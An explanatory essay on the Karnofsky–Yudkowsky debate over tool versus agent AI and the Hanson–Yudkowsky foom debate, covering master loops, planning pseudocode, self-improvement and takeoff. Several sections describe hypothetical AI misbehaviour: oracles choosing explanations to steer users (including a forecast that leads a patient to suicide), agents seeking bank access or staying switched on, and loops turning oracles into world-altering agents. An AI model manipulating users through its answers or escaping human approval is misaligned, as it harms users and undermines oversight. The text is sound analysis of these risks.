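# Tool AI, Agentic AI and the Intelligence Explosion: What Karnofsky and Yudkowsky Argued and What Current Systems Show

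## The two disputes and the terms they use

Tool AI is a proposed kind of very capable artificial intelligence that works out answers or plans, displays them, and leaves every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 and 2012 that it would be much safer than agent AI, which chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few to donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tool AI was not as safe or as natural a design as it sounded. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

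In an earlier dispute, in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI able to improve itself could surpass human ability so fast that nobody else would have time to respond. Writers call this rapid improvement an "intelligence explosion" or "foom", the word Yudkowsky used.

Both disputes concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. The people arguing often meant something stronger. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) used the term for a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.

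### One request and three kinds of system

Suppose a patient types "find the cheapest cure for my disease". A tool scores each treatment in its data on price and chance of success, then shows a ranked list with the likely effects of each treatment. The patient can choose one, change the settings or close the window. An oracle, a system that can only answer questions, returns the name of a drug. An agent orders the drug, books the clinic and pays the bill.

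To a user, a tool and an oracle look much alike, and writers differ on what separates them. Karnofsky understood the oracles then under discussion to have goals of their own, whereas his tool would have none. In the comments under Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), one reader suggested that an oracle has a lasting goal of giving good advice, which gives it a reason to influence things beyond the question it was asked, while a tool reports the plans that score highest and has no goal for what happens afterward. The reader was not sure that this distinction would hold up.

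### The terms

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. For the patient's request, the rule might award 100 points for a cure and subtract one point for every $100 spent. The agent ignores anything the rule omits, so a $100 cure that blinds the patient scores 99, while a $5,000 cure that does not scores only 50. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of any program, including Google Maps, but claimed that no such function drives Google Maps.

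An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps it achieve another goal. For example, an agent that has to pay for the drug needs access to the patient's bank account and needs to stay switched on until the order goes through, although the request mentioned neither.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts during training. Developers first train it to predict text. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model assigns a high probability to "Paris", and it produces whole answers by predicting one fragment after another. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. For example, a model might write a hundred versions of a small program while other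 software tests each one. The training then makes the model more likely to use the approaches that worked. Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working toward its answer.

A master loop is a small program that repeatedly asks a model what to do next and carries out the answer. The idea appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. A master loop around the patient's tool would ask for the next step toward the cheapest cure, send the email or the payment, feed back the result and ask again. This is one way to turn a model that answers into a system that acts over many steps, which people now call agentisation. A common measure of such systems is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success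 rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier or faster. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) used the phrase more narrowly, for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. He explained the principle with a bond. If the holder sets the interest aside, it grows linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If the holder buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to the total so far, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). At 5 percent a year, a $100 bond earns $250 over fifty years in the first case and about $1,047 in the second, with yearly compounding. The bond illustrates the effect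 of reinvesting returns, but the disputants disagreed about whether AI research yields returns of that kind, and how large they are. The "self" in the phrase doesn't matter much, because, as Tallinn remarked, an AI that programs another AI might be enough for an explosion.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, calls a takeoff "soft" when the AI improves itself over years or decades. Karnofsky and Tallinn used "hard" for a takeoff that leaves people no time to react. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a later account of the scenario associated with Yudkowsky, describes a small team's system going from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or maybe months.

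### Who argued, and when

The debate over rapid self-improvement came first. Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University, opened it in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and he and Yudkowsky exchanged posts for several weeks. They debated again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

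GiveWell came to the subject because donors kept asking about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In May 2011 Karnofsky called Tallinn to discuss the reasons. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call, and Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email until late June. They wrote mostly about a hypothetical machine that Karnofsky called "Google Maps AGI", because it would suggest a course of action the way a map program suggests a route.

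Karnofsky published his long critique of the Institute on LessWrong in May 2012. He explained that GiveWell had until recently confined itself to areas such as international aid, but that a new branch, GiveWell Labs, could consider any cause. GiveWell as a whole endorsed the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were Karnofsky's alone.

The design of future AI mattered to a charity rating because the Institute expected the first AGI to be an agent with a utility function. It wanted to work out in advance how to make that function "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky argued that if the first AGI were instead a tool with no utility function, donors would be paying for a theory that nobody needed. He also suggested that the Institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of machine. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*,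 Yudkowsky (2012) rejected the tool design. He also rejected the inference that a tool would make the Institute's work unnecessary, because building a safe tool would require nearly the same skills and much of the same research.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were discussing programs that search through possible actions and score them. The dispute is now of practical interest because of large language models, which came later and work by predicting text. OpenAI's GPT-3 made these models widely known among researchers in 2020, and ChatGPT did the same for the public in November 2022. Within months, programmers were putting master loops around them. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was an early and popular example.

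### Where the disputes separate and where they meet

One dispute is about whether the AI or its user acts, and the other is about how fast AI ability grows. A person can hold any combination of views on the two. Karnofsky thought that a tool could be extremely dangerous without improving itself, since it would help its user get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using one to gain control of the world than about a program escaping human control.

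He also thought that a tool could arrive suddenly. He wrote to Tallinn that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight by using faster and more reliable hardware to run procedures that humans already understood. A good enough understanding of prediction might have the same result, even if the program could not modify its own code. So a fast takeoff does not by itself imply an agent, or even self-improvement.

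Self-improvement does not have to involve an agent. Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff repeatedly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until the company can dominate most industries. People make every decision in that story. Karnofsky described an automated version, in which a tool goes through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, after which the process stops and yields a new tool. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of part of the critique, suggested that the tool print the code it recommended and that people decide whether to install it.

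The two disputes overlap on the question of what people would do with a strong tool AI. Tallinn expected its developers to use it on itself, much as programmers use compilers to compile compilers. He thought this would be by far the easiest gain available to a developer with no concern for safety. Karnofsky answered that he would ask for medical advances or superweapons first, and that a machine able to improve its own general intelligence could probably deliver those already. Yet he too expected developers to ask a budding AGI how to improve it and then consider its suggestions. Both men therefore expected AI to help build AI, but they disagreed about whether people would keep reading the suggestions before acting on them. Tallinn thought that rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. If he was right, faster improvement makes it harder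 to keep an AI as a tool that only makes suggestions.

### Three senses of "tool"

Much of the later argument depends on the word "tool", which Karnofsky's critique uses in three senses. In the first, a tool has no goals, with "no motivations and no driving utility function". In the second, it has no power to act, because its programmers have replaced the instruction to execute the best plan with an instruction to display it. In the third, a person approves each step. Karnofsky used this third sense when he discussed data collection, proposing that people review the system's requests at first and drop particular checks once experience had shown them to be unnecessary.

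A system can have some of these properties without the others. An oracle that has goals but can only print text lacks the power to act, though it may have a reason to slant its answers. A script that orders whichever drug tops the list can act, but it has no goal that lasts beyond the order. An agent that waits for the patient to click "yes" before every payment has a goal and can act on it, but a person still approves each step. Two people could reasonably call any one of these systems a tool and still agree on very little about its safety.

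In his reply, Yudkowsky treated the safety gained from routing plans through people, from requiring their approval, and from ruling out self-modification as separate quantities, each needing its own estimate. He added that he had made little progress in saying precisely what human approval achieves.

Later sections keep the three senses apart because different evidence bears on each. Whether a system can act is the easiest to establish, since researchers can inspect its permissions. Whether it has goals is harder to establish, because researchers have to infer the answer from its behavior in tests. Approval depends on the person as much as on the system. Armstrong pointed out that the best plan for a large aim might consist of funding one laboratory, emailing one politician and typing a string of commands, so the person approving it would be judging the tool's own summary of where those steps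 lead.

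## Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Karnofsky's 2012 critique made three main objections to the Singularity Institute's reasoning. The second is the argument for tools, which builds on the first. In the first, Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built an AGI, had written what it believed to be a Friendly utility function, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the supporting argument. If the Institute switched the machine on, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 percent. He thought that the argument might contain a mistake, that the programmers might have written down the wrong values, or that the machine might have a flawed model of the world that nobody could detect until the machine had already changed a great deal in the world. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans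 usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky only had to show that a tool would be safer than an agent with the best utility function anyone could realistically write, not that it would be safe in every situation. He thought it would be safer because people could look at its output, object to it and try again before anything happened in the world.

### The Google Maps example

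Google Maps scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can print the route, send it to a phone, or change some settings to get a different one. Karnofsky noted that the program is far better than he is at planning routes, yet it would gain nothing by tricking him.

Karnofsky thought that all the software he knew worked essentially as a tool, including Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could run as a tool or as an agent. On the show, it picked an answer and spoke it, which made it an agent in his sense. It could instead have shown its top candidate answers with a score for each and left the choice to a person.

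In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed how a vastly more capable version of Google Maps, Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI", would work. The user types in a goal, such as becoming powerful, and the program returns a set of instructions, with displays of what the world would look like at each stage if the user followed them. The user can then add constraints or change the goal, and the instructions change to match.

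### Calculating and acting as separate steps

Karnofsky defined a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, from an existing data set, D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, explaining what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give high values of P.

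If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what follows it, they can choose what the program does with the result. Karnofsky claimed that they could separate the two in most or all modern software. He also suspected that intelligence has this structure, since it seems to involve listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out, though he was "not highly confident" of this. His evidence in the emails was that people routinely estimate what an action would lead to without performing it, which they must do to compare plans.

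By the same definition, a tool has instructions to find the action that would make P high and to describe that action, but no instruction to make P high in the real world. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" something. He accepted that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery in its summary.

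Karnofsky acknowledged that some kinds of AGI might not have separable steps. Researchers might, for example, copy a human brain into a computer and enhance it without understanding how it worked. But then, he argued, they could not insert a carefully designed utility function either, so the Institute's theory would be no more useful than his. He asked which paths to AGI would let programmers design a utility function by hand but not let them replace an instruction to execute with one to communicate.

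This argument is a strong challenge to someone who expects to write the utility function by hand, as the Institute did. It is weaker against a system that gets its abilities from training, because the programmers may not have written the goal or a separate calculating step.

Karnofsky also complained that the literature assumed from the start that an AI would be an agent. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper, which people often recommended to him, defined an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Yudkowsky had come closest to discussing tools in an earlier post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it ignored ordinary software that finds good answers without acting on them. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director,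 reviewed a draft of the critique and agreed that the Institute had not written a clear answer to the point about tools.

### The pseudocode, line by line

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sent Tallinn a sketch of the program he had in mind and asked which function worried him. In slightly simplified form, it runs as follows:

```
score_for = construct_utility_function(the user's request)
for each action in all_possible_actions:
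    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
    score = score_for(outcome)
    if score beats the best so far, remember this action
report(the remembered action)
```

Suppose a driver asks for a quick route to the airport and prefers to avoid tolls. `construct_utility_function` turns the request into a scoring rule, which might start at 100 points and subtract one point for each minute of driving and two points for each dollar of toll. Karnofsky imagined the function understanding what a speaker wants about as well as another person would.

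The program next goes through the available actions, here three routes. For each one, `prediction_function` uses the stored data on roads and traffic to estimate what would happen if the driver took it. The scoring rule then converts each prediction into a number.

| Route | Predicted outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 35 minutes, $6 toll | 100 − 35 − 12 = 53 |
| Ring road | 42 minutes, no toll | 100 − 42 = 58 |
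| City centre | 55 minutes, no toll | 100 − 55 = 45 |

The motorway leads after the first pass through the loop. The ring road replaces it on the second, and the city centre route does not score higher than the ring road on the third. `report` then displays the ring road on a map. Karnofsky wanted this function to break the chosen action into parts and show predictions for different times and settings. Suppose the driver sees from the display that the toll lowered the motorway's score below the ring road's, and remembers that her employer pays tolls. She removes the toll from the scoring rule, the motorway's score rises to 65, and the program recommends the motorway instead.

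A programmer could turn the tool into an agent by changing only the last line, from `report` to `execute`. In a self-driving car, the agent would make the same calculation from the same data, then set off along the ring road before the driver could mention her employer.

The sketch contains a utility function, although the program is supposedly not driven by one. The function scores the predicted results of each route, not the display, and the program discards it when the request is finished. Hiding the roadworks on the ring road from the map would not raise the score, which is why Karnofsky expected honest reports.

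Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` would have to do something beyond what people and computers could do in 2011. The data and the list of actions would both be fixed, though there would be more data than any person could process. He pictured the prediction function as the human method of turning data into predictions, running on better hardware. A few days earlier, he had reduced the system to two lines, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. Tallinn answered that the prediction function was the part that concerned him, and Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, treated the design as a kind of "planning Oracle".

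### Self-improvement

When Karnofsky suggested tool AI to people who worried about AGI, he usually heard one of three replies. The first was that AGI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims.

Karnofsky answered the second half by pointing to his version of self-improvement, which stops after a fixed number of rounds and leaves a tool at the end. The programmers could also stop it once it reached a set level of intelligence. He thought that even a greedy owner would want something like this. In the emails he described a loop that improves the prediction function, calculates a plan for taking over the world, and checks whether the plan is fast and reliable enough. The loop repeats until the plan passes, then displays it to the owner. He wrote that the last thing such an owner would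 want was to release a program that could change itself beyond recognition and act on its own.

He argued against the first half by pointing out that self-improving algorithms sounded powerful but had not led to many "explosions" in software so far. He then asked how a program could tell whether a change to its own code was an improvement. This is easy for chess because programmers know the rules and can simulate the game, so the program can learn quickly by trial and error. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the entire real world to learn general intelligence the same way, which seemed infeasible. Even in chess, as he understood the history, people had mostly written the winning algorithms themselves and relied on the computer for speed.

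Karnofsky concluded that developers would first have to understand general intelligence well enough to tell a program how to judge its own modifications. But anyone who understood that much could write the algorithm down and run it on fast hardware, which would give them a Google Maps AGI without any self-rewriting. He inferred that any machine able to outdo people at writing such a program would probably count as an AGI already.

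Karnofsky also doubted that the machine could improve itself even then. The human ability to predict evolved through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and the machine would not have that time. A greater intelligence might find improvements anyway, and after Tallinn objected, Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that it could and a substantial chance that it could not, at least not efficiently.

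### Data collection

Another common reply was that a tool has to gather information to score its options, and gathering information is a kind of action. A program looking for a cure might calculate that experimenting on a person would improve its predictions.

Karnofsky answered that the definition dealt with this, because the tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports which data and why, and people decide whether to collect it. In the airport example, it might report that its traffic counts for the ring road are a week old and that newer ones are available. The programmers could also allow a small set of harmless actions chosen in advance, such as sending queries to Google. They would relax human review only gradually, one subject area at a time.

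The answer holds as long as people examine the proposals. Their examination also slows the tool, which may have to stop and wait when it most needs information.

### The race for power, and malicious users

The remaining reply was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and beat rival teams. Karnofsky did not try to refute this, but argued that it supported a different conclusion from the Institute's. Conventional wisdom holds that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being very sure that it will help and not harm. A programmer who released an agent to win a race would be ignoring that advice out of greed, and would hardly stop to apply Friendliness theory, which would slow the project just as testing would. Karnofsky concluded that the sensible response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

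That is a fair reply to the Institute, but it concedes part of the argument. If competition pushes developers towards agents, tools may still be safer, but their safety helps only if people choose to use them.

Karnofsky also acknowledged that a tool could be dangerous with the wrong owner, and called it "an enormously dangerous entity" in his emails to Tallinn. He expected that such an owner could use it to develop superweapons. He thought a head start of about a week might be enough to build an advantage that nobody could overcome, and that the first reckless and unethical person to turn one on would probably win. He thought the machine would be safe if its user had good intentions, and in particular was willing to let other people impose checks and balances. His argument thus attributed much of the danger to the owner rather than the program, but he did not explain in detail how to ensure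 that the owner was a good one.

### Why a strong tool would make earlier safety theory moot

Karnofsky thought that if a tool-AGI came first, it would probably help so much in thinking about Friendliness that earlier theories of Friendliness would no longer matter. People could examine its reasoning and predictions. They could also test a proposed utility function safely by asking the tool what an agent with that function would do, then revising the function before building the agent.

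A much narrower system might be enough. In the emails, Karnofsky suggested a "philosopher AI" that could only do philosophy, but at a superhuman level. It would quickly surpass everything the Institute had written. Alternatively, a system specialised in psychology and social science might show that Friendliness theory would have practically no influence on the people who eventually developed AGI. More generally, he argued that if knowledge will only become useful in a very distant technological future, someone will probably have built a tool by then that produces it far more efficiently. He compared some of the Institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

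Amodei raised a related doubt during the phone call. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague ideas that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Amodei later reviewed a draft of the 2012 critique, although Karnofsky noted that the reviewers did not necessarily agree with it.

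Tool-AGI was less central to Karnofsky's forecast than it was to the dispute. At the end of the emails he wrote that the most likely outcome was that narrow AI, meaning systems good at particular tasks, would make the Institute's work irrelevant. He considered it another very strong possibility that everyone had the whole framework wrong. He expected an AGI, if one appeared, to be a tool, but he gave all AGI scenarios together a relatively small share of the probability.

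The mootness argument also depends on the tool being trustworthy about safety. If the tool could give subtly wrong or slanted answers about what a proposed agent would do, its users would need an independent way to check them, which might require a theory.

### Five expectations that can be checked

Karnofsky's argument contains several expectations about how AI would develop. Later evidence can count for or against each of them.

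| What Karnofsky expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Tool mode is the default form of advanced AI | Developers build their most capable systems mainly to act |
| Connecting a tool to an automatic "master" is neither easy nor tempting | Ordinary programmers do it quickly, and many people want the result |
| A tool has no reason to mislead its user | A system that only answers questions slants its answers in ways that simple error does not explain |
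| Useful self-improvement comes with or after strong general ability | AI greatly speeds up AI research while remaining well below human ability in other fields |
| Developers will not obtain general intelligence through trial and error | Trial-and-error training produces broad ability without a simulation of the whole world |

Of these claims, Karnofsky was most confident that tool AI was the default. When Tallinn told him that he would have to show that a Google Maps AGI was overwhelmingly likely to come first, he replied that he thought it was. Nearly all software until then had worked as a partner to humans, making predictions and suggestions, so he expected others to explain why AGI had to be different.

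Within days, Karnofsky became less sure that adding a master loop would be difficult. On 15 May 2011 he wrote that hooking up one's car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". On 25 May Tallinn asked whether it would be rather trivial to add a main loop that used the predictor to pursue a goal. Karnofsky answered the next day, "Probably though not definitely." He was still unsure how much a program could accomplish if it could only send packets of data, compared with a well-funded, able-bodied human. His argument then rested mainly on the claim that adding such a loop would not be tempting, because he believed that people do not connect software to something that acts until they are very confident that it is safe.

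Karnofsky's expectation of honesty follows from the structure of the pseudocode, so it holds only for systems with that structure. If developers scored the displays as well as the routes, for example by how much users liked them, the program would earn points for a pleasing display whether or not it was accurate. The 2011 sketch doesn't include such scoring, but developers do something quite similar when they train a system on people's reactions to its answers.

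The last two expectations are linked. Karnofsky expected self-improvement to come late largely because he thought trial and error could not produce general intelligence, so developers would have to understand it first. If trial and error works better than he expected, he has much less reason to think self-improvement will come late. He told Tallinn that a machine could easily be intelligent enough to create all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, and still be unable to make changes that it knew would improve its own general intelligence.

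### What he changed in 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that had grown out of GiveWell Labs. That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate of it. He gave the details in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

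Most of the change was in Karnofsky's view of experts. In 2012 he had wondered why so few relevant experts endorsed the Institute's arguments, and had guessed that they knew of strong counterarguments but hadn't bothered to publish them. The distinction between tools and agents was his best candidate for such a counterargument, partly because friends in technical fields often found it intuitive. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of appearing unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to arguments much like the Institute's. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher respond with anything like his distinction, which made him think the distinction was less likely to be important.

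This is good evidence about why experts had been silent but weaker evidence about whether tools are safer than agents, since an argument can be sound even if few specialists have thought of it.

He also listed several lesser reasons, including improvements in the Institute's operations and his own greater optimism about speculative, long-term projects. Another reason, which he covered in only a few sentences, was that he had learned more about reinforcement learning and about deep learning, which trains large neural networks. With reinforcement learning, he wrote, it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He had recognised these possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely.

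A reader of the pseudocode can look up each route's score and see what produced it. A trained network may contain no such list of scores. If developers trained it by letting it act and rewarding success, it may also have no separate planning step that they could connect to a display.

Karnofsky did not retract his case for tool AI. He wrote that he did not think the approach had "no potential", but that he saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible. He did not say that a tool would have a reason to mislead its user, or that an agent would be as safe as a tool that worked. He also did not return to the master loop, the race for power or the order in which self-improvement would arrive. In a closing discussion of how mistaken he had been, he considered whether stubbornness or faulty logic had held him back, but did not mention the tool argument. He has since joined Anthropic,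 where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of increasingly capable models.

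## Yudkowsky's and Tallinn's replies on tool AI

Yudkowsky had objected to the idea of a question-answering AI four years before Karnofsky published his critique. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, a blog post from August 2008, he argued that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose which facts to look for, which methods to try, and which of countless possible answers to return. Almost all of those answers are useless, so something in the machine has to steer strongly toward the few good ones. He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless, as when someone glances at a watch and says "7:30" without noticing that they wanted anything.

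Yudkowsky also doubted that programmers could simply give the machine a goal of leaving the world alone. He had heard a proposal, which he called silly, to assign an infinitely negative score to any effect on the world other than the answers themselves. Because even a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything around it, every option would score minus infinity, so the rule could not rank them. He argued that giving an oracle the right goal was a hard problem of the same kind as Friendly AI, not that building one was impossible.

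Chess programs support Karnofsky's answer that ordinary software finds good answers without acting on them. A chess program rejects millions of poor moves to find a good one, which is strong steering in Yudkowsky's sense, but it does not try to get a faster computer because its only options are chess moves. The 2008 argument therefore shows that a system must search to give good answers, but not that it will search over actions in the world. The argument is stronger for a machine that also decides how to gather information and rewrites its own code, which is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

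### Four parts the pseudocode leaves unexplained

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply examined Karnofsky's pseudocode in more detail. Karnofsky saw prediction as the one difficult step, but Yudkowsky listed four that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for plans, and explaining the chosen plan. He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they would work.

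Yudkowsky raised the difficulty with the world model in the comments below his reply, after Karnofsky suggested making the discussion more precise by imagining a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts by combining a huge number of programs, each of which predicts only the next piece of sensory data, a 1 or a 0. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. A user who wanted to know how many people would survive a plan would not know where in these programs to find the people.

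Karnofsky replied that programmers already cope with this problem. He can understand the display in Google Maps, for example, even though the program does not work the way he thinks. Yudkowsky thought this example was too easy, and pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, so it would be much harder to work out why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good displays for that purpose. He asked for examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed, which would have been better evidence than either man's intuition.

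The pseudocode searches for plans by trying every action, which a real planner can rarely do. Yudkowsky said he would start designing a route planner with a standard method, A\* search. For each partial route, the program adds the travel time so far, g, to an estimate of the remaining time, h, and extends the route with the lowest total, f = g + h. If h never overestimates, the program finds the fastest route. Weighted A\*, which searches faster, uses f = g + wh, where w is greater than 1. It may miss the fastest route, but the route it returns takes at most w times as long. If w is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the program might return one that takes 55. The route it returns depends on how it searched, even if it knows the exact travel time for every road.

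Exhaustive search seems even less promising for the Rubik's Cube. Each of its six faces can turn in three ways, so there are 18 possible moves and 18²⁰, or about 10²⁵, sequences of 20 moves. A computer testing a billion sequences a second would need about 400 million years to try them all. Although it is easy to check whether a given sequence solves the cube, nobody can tell how many moves separate two positions just by looking at them. By Yudkowsky's account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Even then, they could not give the shortest solution for every position.

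A machine that plans in the real world has far more options than that, so its answers will depend on both its scoring rule and which plans its search method generates most easily. Someone who had checked only the scoring rule would not know what kind of plan to expect.

Yudkowsky also used the cube to question Karnofsky's picture of human prediction running on faster hardware. People found 20-move solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle, inventing an algorithm and running it on computers, not by using their natural planning ability for longer. He concluded that a machine able to outdo humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own programs. One reader objected that automated theorem provers had already found results that no human had, without doing either. That is a good counterexample for narrow problems with exact rules, but a weaker one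 for a machine meant to plan for any goal a user types in.

### The problem of the report

Karnofsky expected honest reports from a tool AI because its rule for scoring plans ignored how the results were displayed to users. Yudkowsky doubted that programmers could keep the display out of the rule for long. The true explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible moves. Similarly, a planning oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, and biologists might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after accepting a dozen such answers without being able to check them, users would ask for plans they could understand.

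Programmers would then have to define a good explanation more precisely than "tell the user what the plan would do." In Yudkowsky's version, the program would model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Displaying a plan would itself be an action, because the program would choose what to display according to its effect on a person.

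He illustrated the danger with an example from another LessWrong reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die whatever they do, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. It predicts that the patient will respond by ending their own life, which would get rid of the disease at no cost, so the answer receives an excellent score.

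Yudkowsky considered three things that programmers might reward, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| What earns a high score | What the program might display |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs turn out to be accurate | A grim forecast that comes true because the user believes it |
| The outcome is good by the program's definition | A false statement that leads the user to choose the plan with that outcome |
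| The user is happy | Advice that persuades the user to take drugs |

Rewarding accuracy can encourage harmful forecasts, even though it sounds like the safest option. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients would recover with treatment, and the program earns a point for each correct forecast. It earns 60 points if it predicts recovery for everyone. If it instead predicts death for everyone, 95 patients might give up treatment and die, along with two of the five who continue. The program would then earn 97 points for forecasts that caused most of the deaths.

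Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly argued in *Tools versus agents* that the rule for judging summaries takes the place of an agent's Friendly utility function, and that an error in it could be as harmful. Programmers could not solve the problem by asking people to choose the best of several summaries, because those people would not know what the plans really involved. A program trained on toy problems might still summarise badly when a plan affected the whole future of humanity.

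Readers of that post disagreed about whether a tool would have this problem. One argued that a tool has no reason to favour a particular display. Another replied that this depends on whether the score takes account of how people react to reading the plan. What the map displays doesn't change the length of any journey in the airport example, but in the disease example the answer changes what the patient does, and the program counts the result in its score.

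Programmers could avoid the problem by designing a fixed display and leaving the reader's reaction out of the score. That works for a map because they know in advance that drivers want to see roads and travel times. A tool that answers any question has to work out what to show, so programmers need some way to tell it which displays are useful. Yudkowsky claimed that he could find a serious flaw in any proposed design once its author made it precise enough. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and his challenge does not prove that every design will fail.

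### Software that acts without asking

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool because nearly all existing software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs they interact with and overlook the rest. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and correct skids, and factory robots move, all without a person approving each action. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that in most cases human advice takes too much time or adds too little. Programmers ask for it mainly when people can still do something the software cannot. For example, a person might suggest a route to a proof and leave a theorem prover to follow it.

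These examples refute the claim that software normally leaves actions to people. They are weaker evidence against Karnofsky's view of how developers behave, since he had told Tallinn that people let software act only once they are very confident that it is safe. Engineers can test a fuel system thoroughly and know what it can change, so their willingness to let it act does not show that they would give the same freedom to a planner with a far wider range of actions.

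Yudkowsky used the same examples to defend the Institute against the charge of neglecting tool AI. He argued that if software does not usually wait for approval, tool AI is not an obvious default that every writer should discuss. He added that earlier AI researchers such as John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not treated it as the obvious answer, and that the leading textbook's three and a half pages on AI risk did not mention it. This is a reasonable defence of the Institute's choice of topics, but it has little bearing on whether tools are safer.

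### Tallinn's master loop and his three scenarios

In his emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn argued that a trivial program could make even a tool with accurate displays part of an agent. He imagined a master loop that asks an oracle which packets of data, sent over the internet, would most reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The loop sends those packets and asks again, so the two programs together pursue a goal even though the oracle only answers questions.

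Tallinn described three scenarios for a limited oracle:

- The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought it would then be no more powerful than its creators, so he did not count its arrival as a takeoff.
- The oracle can predict the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and it makes them. This leads to recursive self-improvement.
- The oracle could improve itself but does not. This is the closest to Karnofsky's tool.

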